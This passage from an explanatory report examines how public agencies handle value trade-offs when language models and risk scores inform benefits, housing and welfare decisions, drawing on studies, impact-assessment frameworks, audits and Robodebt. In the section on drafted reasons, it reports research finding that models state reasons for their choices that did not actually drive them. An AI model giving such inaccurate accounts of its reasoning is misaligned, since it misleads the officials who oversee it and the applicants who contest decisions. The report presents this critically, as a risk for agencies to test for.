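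The department could test whether the model helps by also reviewing some randomly selected claims, then comparing the errors found and the number of people with correct claims in each group. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, has promised that analysts who don't run the department's models will oversee the checks for bias, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. If they publish selection rates and results for each protected group, Parliament will have the figures that Spencer asked for.

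## When a language model makes the trade-off

In the DWP's test, a model selects claims and staff decide them. An agency can also give a language model the whole file and ask for a summary, a draft decision or a recommendation. The model could then read the letter from the carer's doctor, which the benefits program had no field for. But it has no setting like a risk model's threshold, which officials can look up and change. The weight it gives to fraud, hardship or speed depends on its training, the agency's instructions and the wording of the file.

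A language model can settle a value conflict just by summarizing a file. Suppose a 40-page file mentions the man's four months of care once, on page 31. A summary that gave only his nine months of unemployment would be accurate, but a caseworker who read nothing else would refuse him. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, warn that language models make such "micro-decisions" about which information to include.

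*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports on work with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families in its system too long. The study tested whether Llama 3.1, an older model, could track a family's progress from case notes. The model could help signal progress towards the goals in a family's service plan, but it missed developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff would have wanted the help.

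### Tests with explicit value conflicts

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared language models with two groups from a 2022 survey: a representative sample of 607 Americans and 140 AI practitioners. The researchers screened 23 models and gave 15 of them three tasks. They gave the eight most consistent models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3, a fourth task. They ran every prompt 50 times and presented each conflict in both directions, such as privacy at the expense of fairness and the reverse.

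| Task | Result for the eight most consistent models |
|---|---|
| Choose the five most important of 12 values | Fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy, the same five as the practitioners; the US sample had performance instead of fairness |
| Rate values in four settings | Performance highest, human autonomy lowest |
| Choose between two conflicting values | Safety over autonomy and over transparency; usually privacy and fairness over performance |
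| Rank requirements for a software project | Performance first or second in three of the four settings |

The preference for safety over autonomy could matter a great deal in public services. For example, a model with this preference might recommend a care home for a frail man who wants to stay in his own flat. Both human groups had the same preference, so it isn't unique to models. But a general preference among survey respondents doesn't settle what an agency should do when the man can decide for himself.

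The models' ratings were a poor guide to how they ranked the requirements. Yamani and colleagues report that 78% of the ranks in the two tasks were within two places of each other, but two random rankings of six items without ties would agree this closely on 67% of ranks on average. Exact matches made up 17.7%, against 16.7% by chance. The settings were medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, so the study provides little direct evidence about benefits or housing.

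In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,440 questions built from 12 pairs of opposing values. When the models moved from a general questionnaire to concrete conflicts, eight gave lower priority to the welfare of all people, and all ten gave higher priority to the welfare of people close at hand. This shift suits public bodies poorly, because they owe strangers equal treatment.

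Instructions in the prompt also changed the models' priorities. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, assigning the model the role of a stakeholder on one side of the conflict shifted its priorities towards that side, and assigning the opposite role reversed the shift. Some of this is the model following instructions, since the prompt asked for one side's case. Still, an agency that opens its prompt with "You are a fraud investigator" may change the trade-off before the model reads the file. Prompts that demanded an immediate choice and warned of systemic failure raised the priority of security in all ten models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral also shifts with the language of the prompt.

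Buying a second model to check the first may not help much. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made almost identical value choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, while the answers of 47 people varied widely.

### From stated dilemmas to casework

Unlike a test question, a benefits file doesn't name the two values in conflict, so the model first has to recognize the four months of care as a reason for doubt. *D2VBench* (2026) adds that multiple-choice questions compress a dilemma and hide the reasoning behind the answer. A model that gives good answers may also act differently in practice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for others when asked directly than they showed in their choices in games.

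An agency learns more from a model's decisions on realistic files, because these can reveal the hidden threshold. Suppose the model recommends whether to check a claim. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the claim is wrong, *M* the cost of missing a wrong claim and *N* the cost of a needless check. A check is worthwhile if:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, or *p* > *N*/(*M* + *N*)

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check, a file should be checked when the chance of an error is above 20%. If the model recommends checks only above 40%, that threshold implies that a missed error is just 1.5 times as bad. An analyst can find the model's threshold by comparing its estimates with its recommendations on a few hundred past files.

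In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a fuller version of this method on medical diagnoses, with the extra option of deferring the decision. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. When asked for their weights, the models tended to overstate how much more they weighted a missed illness than a false alarm. The weights they reported for the task as a whole accounted for only 24% to 58% of their decisions.

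Writing the desired weights into the prompt only partly worked. Decisions usually shifted in the intended direction, but GPT-5's shifted in the opposite direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. Adding a probability to the prompt also made the models less likely to defer. A risk score in a file could therefore change how a language model balances the values, much as risk scores did for the judges in Green's review.

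Reasons drafted by a model need similar caution. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. They also inferred the deciding attribute statistically from each model's earlier choices. The named attribute matched the inferred one 61% of the time overall and 70% of the time for policies. The inferred attribute is itself an estimate, so some mismatches may be errors in the inference. But a model can write a fluent refusal letter that gives a reason that didn't drive its recommendation. An official who signs such a letter should check that the stated reason would justify the refusal by itself.

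### Values laundering

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system hides a normative choice behind apparent neutrality. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok would divide a hypothetical social budget for Spain and Germany among 12 areas of spending. Every division favours some people over others, but a minister could easily present a model's percentages as neutral analysis.

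In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) sees the most serious risk in openly political choices and expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions, such as those about benefits. The carer's case suggests that high-volume decisions aren't so safe. The case looks like a routine match of facts to criteria, so nobody expects it to involve a political choice.

Laundering also predates AI, and Caputo notes that critics have made the same charge against scientific advice. He argues that models could expose trade-offs by showing who gains and who loses under each option. The housing panel could ask a model for the best case for and against the points system before its members deliberate and vote. A model will readily argue either side, which makes its own recommendation suspect but is useful for this purpose.

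The other argument for models is consistency. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which the legally correct result depended on whether a case fell under Kansas law, which caps damages for injuries, or Nebraska law, which doesn't. A GPT model reached the correct result in every case, and human judges did so in 52%. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. In the same researchers' earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o followed precedent more strictly than judges did.

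That would help applicants whose result now depends on which caseworker opens the file. But a model that applied the original six-month rule perfectly would refuse every carer. *Judge AI* contrasts formalists, who want judges to follow precedent, with realists, who want them to depart from it for good moral or practical reasons. A formalist can welcome the 100% without reservation, but a realist would first ask why the judges departed from the law.

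One model applied the law perfectly, while others followed Yamin's weights only partly. The models and subjects differed, but so did the instructions. The law in the experiment determined a single answer, whereas a weight requires the model to estimate a probability and then do the balancing. An agency should therefore write its policy as definite rules wherever it can.

### A written order of priorities

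"Be fair and efficient" would leave nearly everything to the model. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise the practice of stating values as unstructured text, because vague principles fail in new situations and designers then have to keep patching them. Reasons and limits help. For the benefit in the example, the agency might write:

1. Apply the published eligibility rules.
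2. Leave maternity leave and full-time care for a close relative out of the six months, because the limit is there to reserve the benefit for people with recent ties to work.
3. Ask for missing evidence before recommending a refusal, but for no longer than 30 days.
4. Refer any case that these rules don't settle.

Without the 30 days, the third rule would always put accuracy ahead of speed. Someone with authority over the policy should approve the list, because a supplier's engineer who fills the gaps would be making policy.

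### A paired case

To find out whether the model follows the list, the agency can write pairs of test files that differ in one morally relevant fact. One pair is the carer's file and a copy in which he spent the same four months travelling. The rules exclude the time spent caring and count the time spent travelling, so the model should recommend paying the carer and refusing the traveller. Two further versions test other things. The results are invented and assume 50 runs of each file.

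| How the applicant spent the four months | Right answer | Pay | Refuse | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He nursed his father | Pay | 46 | 1 | 3 |
| He travelled | Refuse | 0 | 49 | 1 |
| She nursed her father | Pay | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| He nursed a neighbour | Refer | 31 | 12 | 7 |

The first two rows show that the model responds to the care, as it should. The third changes only the applicant's sex, which should make no difference. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), if changing only an inadmissible feature would have changed the outcome, that is evidence that the decision is morally and legally problematic. But the gap between 46 and 48 could easily be due to chance. The agency would need about 550 runs of each file to distinguish reliably between rates of 92% and 96%.

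The worst fault is in the neighbour's case, where the policy doesn't say whether care for a neighbour counts, but the model decided the question anyway in 43 of 50 runs. The agency could add an explicit instruction about carers who aren't relatives. A safer fix is a conventional program that sends every such file to a person, whatever the model recommends.

Repeated runs also show how much an applicant's result depends on luck. A real applicant gets one run, so about 8% of men in the carer's position would get a refusal or a referral instead of a payment. Because this estimate comes from only 50 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Turning off the randomness in the model's output would make it give the same answer to the same file, but a slightly different letter from the doctor might still change that answer. The agency should therefore vary the wording, and move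 the mention of care to page 31 to see whether a summary still includes it. It should also give the same files to caseworkers, who may be less consistent than the model. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it refuses the carer all 50 times.

An agency could grade the model's written reasoning using criteria from the *MoReBench* (2025) scoring guide, such as whether a response notes the conflicts, leaves out morally irrelevant factors and states its assumptions. The agency should rerun the whole set of tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

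### Benchmarks for public-sector agents

Published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, can't yet replace this work. Rystrøm and colleagues examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They looked for benchmarks with realistic public-sector tasks that form a connected process, and with results on cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria, and only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness. A language model did most of the sorting, and its classifications of what counts as a process often differed from the researchers' own. But it applied that criterion more loosely than they did, so the shortage is probably real.

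*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 models for use by the Dutch government on quality, bias and efficiency, but largely leaves open which of them fit governmental values. Rystrøm's team found only eight benchmarks that test a connected process specific to the public sector. These benchmarks cover judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so an agency that wants to know how a model treats carers will have to write the test files itself.

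## Recording, contesting and revising the decision

After an agency settles a value conflict, other people will need to know how it did so. A new manager may want to change a threshold, or a rejected applicant may want to know why the agency accepted a risk that fell on them. The record below continues the housing example and assumes that the panel's split vote went to the elected council.

| Part of the record | Entry |
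|---|---|
| Options considered | Interpretable model; points system; deep model (excluded because it uses data without consent); current queue (excluded because both remaining options are more accurate and more equal) |
| Values affected | Accuracy, and equal error rates between two groups |
| Evidence | Tests on 1,000 past applications from each group: the model was wrong in 18% and 22% of cases, the points system in 28% of both |
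| Value that gave way, and why | Equal error rates, because both groups get fewer wrong decisions with the model |
| Who decided | The city council, by 9 votes to 6, after the panel voted 14 to 11 for the model |
| Dissent | Eight of the panel's 13 applicants and tenants opposed the model, because the group with more errors had been kept out of public housing for decades |
| Results that would reopen the choice | An error gap above six points in the first year, or a new option that is as accurate with a smaller gap |
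| Review date | Twelve months after launch |

The fourth entry is the hardest to write because officials must admit a loss. They may prefer to write that they "balanced accuracy and fairness", but that phrase would describe the points system equally well. They should also finish the record before launch, since people who already know the results can adjust their reasons to fit them.

De Fine Licht and Folland also recommend documenting dissenting views and setting review periods. Their sample decision form includes the option of using no AI, which the agency rejects because the current process causes unacceptable harm. That reason isn't sufficient, because the agency could improve the process without AI by hiring more staff or changing a bad rule. A record should therefore include an improved version of the current process among the options. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State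 Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says too many American state leaders consider how to use AI without first asking whether to use it.

Scores can't replace written reasons. De Fine Licht and Folland rate each harm from 1 to 5 for severity, avoidability and how far the system alone causes it. Their key gives a fully avoidable harm a 5, but their formula multiplies severity by six minus each of the other two scores, so more avoidable harms get lower totals. They rate the harms of SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, at 5, 4 and 5 and call this a high concern, but the formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 out of a possible 125. This is probably a slip, since one of their tables uses the opposite scale, but an official who recorded only the total would have made a serious harm look minor.

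### Canada's scored questionnaire

Many agencies already have to complete an impact assessment, a written study of a system's likely effects on people and rights. Canadian federal departments use the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the May 2026 version, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

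A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. It stays there with 61 safeguard points, but a 62nd takes it past the 80% mark, which lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves it to Level II. A single point can therefore determine whether the department must have a human make the final decision, which the directive requires only at Level III and above.

Consultation is worth at most ten of the 77 safeguard points, so a department could earn the deduction without any of them. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which is correct. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that not knowing the answer lowers the score.

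Adding up the points also hides conflicts. Questions about data can contribute 55 points, and questions about the effects on people's rights, health and finances can contribute 52. A system that threatens privacy can get the same total as one that threatens people's income, and the department never has to say which matters more. The total is still useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs.

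The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a completed form for a model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance recalculations. The model prioritises cases with a significant impact on "claimants or the EI program", but those interests can differ. A case in which a claimant is owed $500 and needs it for rent may matter most to claimants, while a $5,000 overpayment may matter most to the programme. If officers can handle only one of the two cases this week, somebody has to choose between them, and the record should include that choice.

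### The EU and Council of Europe assessments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk AI systems. Each body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval.

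Like the Act's rules on human oversight, this duty doesn't apply to stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then need to comply only if they change substantially, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. The 2026 amendment that delayed the duty also lets agencies refer to or copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment (Council of the EU, 2026). This saves work, but an agency that starts from a privacy document may give less thought to equality or the right to social assistance. The EU's AI Office still has to produce a template questionnaire. Meanwhile, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives public authorities a five-phase method.

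The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more member states than the EU, has its own method, called HUDERIA. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a detailed set of risk questions in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements:

1. The team analyses the system's context and decides whether it needs a fuller assessment.
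2. It consults the people who may be affected.
3. It assesses each possible harm by its seriousness, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is.
4. It plans how to respond, preferring to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only then to compensate them.

The first element includes "zero questions", such as whether existing processes would solve the problem better and whether the agency has the resources to manage the risks. These questions are meant to help the team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so HUDERIA comes closest of these methods to making somebody resolve a conflict. But HUDERIA is voluntary, and users may skip parts of it and choose their own method of weighing. Its order of responses also doesn't help when avoiding one harm causes another, for example when deleting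 bank data protects privacy but leads to more wrongful refusals.

| Method | Status in December 2026 | Result | What the agency can leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Mandatory for federal systems under the directive | An impact level that determines the required safeguards | Which interest gives way to which |
| Article 27 | Law, but not yet applicable | A list of affected groups, risks and responses | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risks |
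| HUDERIA | Voluntary | A risk analysis and a plan to reduce harm | How much each harm and benefit counts |

An agency can complete any of the three assessments without stating which value it gave lower priority, so it should attach a decision record that states this. A longer questionnaire would work less well, because staff who have to fill in a hundred boxes are likely to copy answers from the last project.

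### What audits have found

Audits suggest that many agencies don't even list their AI systems properly. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the national Algorithm Register. About half had not been properly assessed for risks, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The auditors also found that most of the systems were experiments and that about two-thirds mainly served internal processes. But 120 were in regular use, and only about 22 of the 433 were registered, so even if all 22 were in regular use, roughly 100 of the 120 were missing from the register.

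The Dutch government's *Algorithm Register* has since grown to 1,381 entries, including some from local government and some for algorithms simpler than AI. An analysis by the organisation Algorithm Audit, reported on the website AI Equilibrium, found that 53% of the high-impact algorithms had no impact assessment and that municipalities rated the same type of system differently. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how carefully agencies have examined their systems.

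Later audits elsewhere found similar gaps. In New South Wales, all ten agencies examined in 2026 kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. The National Audit Office of Lithuania found that most institutions did no impact assessments. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) checked Germany's two main platforms against a list of transparency goals and concluded that both probably need several changes to be useful.

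Part of the problem is a lack of knowledge. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported in December 2025 that many people who build or use high-risk AI systems don't know how to assess the risks to rights systematically. The finding is based on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so it explains some failures but can't show how common they are.

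Published documents can also omit the most important information. A statement by Australia's Department of Home Affairs about its use of AI did not make clear whether AI helped prioritise character-based migration decisions, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. Documents released under freedom of information law had already confirmed that the department used AI to look for fraud in visa applications.

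These audits mostly count and check documents, so they provide little evidence about whether an assessment ever changes a decision. There is some evidence that publishing assessments helps people outside government. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how the immigration agency's systems affect his clients' cases, though most applicants don't have a lawyer who does this.

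### What people need to contest a decision

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. The paper argues that information about a public system is meaningful only if it also helps people act. For someone who wants to contest a decision, this requires four things.

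**Notice.** People must know that a decision has been made, that a system contributed to it and how long they have to object. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to give notice before an automated decision. A notice on a website won't reach someone who applied on paper.

**Usable reasons.** The man who nursed his father could contest a letter that said: "We counted nine months without work, from January to September. The limit is six. Maternity leave does not count towards it." He would know which months the program counted and that the agency already makes one exception. A letter saying that he "did not meet the employment criteria" would give him little to contest.

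Contested decisions need an independent reviewer who does not report to the team that built the system or wrote the rule. The reviewer needs the full file, the power to accept new evidence, and enough time to consider both. If the agency keeps its indicators secret, the reviewer must still be able to see them.

When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency needs to correct the rule and search its files for other people it wrongly refused. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses payments to 2,000 people because of such a rule, 5% of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The agency then pays 100 people and leaves 1,900 without their money, even though it decided every appeal correctly.

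A low number of appeals, which managers sometimes treat as a sign that a system works, could equally mean that people are afraid, don't understand the letter or have given up. The agency can check by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how successful appeals can leave a fault in place. From 2015 the government compared benefit recipients' reported income with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often showed only a total for the year. Unless the recipient supplied other evidence, the government spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefit that the averaged income appeared to rule out.

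Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed a benefit from January to June. Averaging her yearly income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. Her reports were accurate, but she has to find old payslips to prove it.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove that a debt existed. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The government accepted the results for the people concerned and did not appeal. First-tier rulings like Carney's were not published, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede a case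 in the Federal Court.

That court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had saved about A$406 million, compared with officials' forecast of about A$4.7 billion. It had cost about A$971 million, resulting in a net loss of A$565 million.

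The government could have tested the first-tier ruling by appealing, even if that ruling settled only one case and officials could reasonably disagree with one tribunal member. A better rule would give an agency a fixed period, such as 28 days, after any ruling that a general method is unlawful, in which it must either appeal publicly or stop using the method and reopen the affected cases. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier rulings that reach significant legal conclusions, which would let other people rely on them.

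An AI impact assessment might not have caught the fault, because averaging is ordinary arithmetic. The AI Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Article 27 would probably not apply to a similar scheme in Europe. An agency's duty to keep a record should depend on how a decision can affect people, whatever the technology.

### Stopping rules and review dates

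A stopping rule states, before a pilot begins, which results will end or suspend it. After Smart Check's pilot failed, staff wanted another year to improve the model. People who have spent years on a system can nearly always think of one more adjustment, so they should agree on the rule before they see any results.

The rule should specify a measure, a number of cases, a limit, who can stop the system, and what happens to people it has already affected. For the welfare checks, a city could write: "After 1,000 applications, the director of social affairs will end the pilot if fewer than half of the model's flags are correct. Caseworkers will then re-examine any payment the pilot delayed."

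Such limits are hard to set because the measured error gap can differ from the true one by chance. The housing record sets the limit at six points. Suppose the office makes 1,000 decisions in the first year, 500 for each group, and checks them all. If the true gap stays at four points, chance alone would push the measured gap above six about one time in five. If the true gap has grown to eight, the measured gap would stay within the limit about equally often, and the office would miss the change.

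Checking more often makes false alarms much more likely. With only about 42 decisions per group each month, an unchanged system would exceed the limit in roughly four months out of ten, and almost certainly at least once a year. The office should therefore use the annual figure to decide whether to reopen the choice, and treat a month over the limit as a reason to read some files. Severe harms need a different rule. One wrongful eviction caused by the system should suspend similar decisions immediately, because more evictions would happen before the office had enough cases for a reliable average.

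A review date helps officials catch changes that nobody wrote a trigger for. The Council of Europe mentions new laws, changes in how officials record data and shifts in people's behaviour, any of which can make an old test misleading. Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level.

Agencies can easily postpone a review, so permission to use systems with severe consequences should expire on the review date unless the council renews it. The agency would then have to justify continuing, whereas normally critics have to justify stopping. If permission expires and the old process no longer has any staff, families could wait months for a home, so the office should keep a fallback, such as the points system, ready to use.

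### Conflicts that were only declared resolved

Sometimes officials write that they have resolved a conflict when they have only stopped discussing it. One sign is that nobody can say who lost out. If officials record that the system protects privacy, fairness and efficiency, they should also record the redesign that made this possible. Another sign is that someone changed a definition after the system failed a test, for example by calling an error gap "acceptable" only once engineers had measured it.

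A promise of human review can also hide an unresolved conflict. If officials can't agree whether caring for a relative should count, and instead write that "caseworkers will consider individual circumstances", they have left the question to caseworkers. This is reasonable if caseworkers have the time and authority to decide and somebody collects their decisions. Otherwise the same dispute will keep coming up in appeals.

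Missing objections are easier to detect, because a reader can compare the record with what the objectors wrote. Amsterdam's research platform, for instance, left out the Participation Council's demand to end Smart Check. The omission in Robodebt was more serious. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 left out that advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed.
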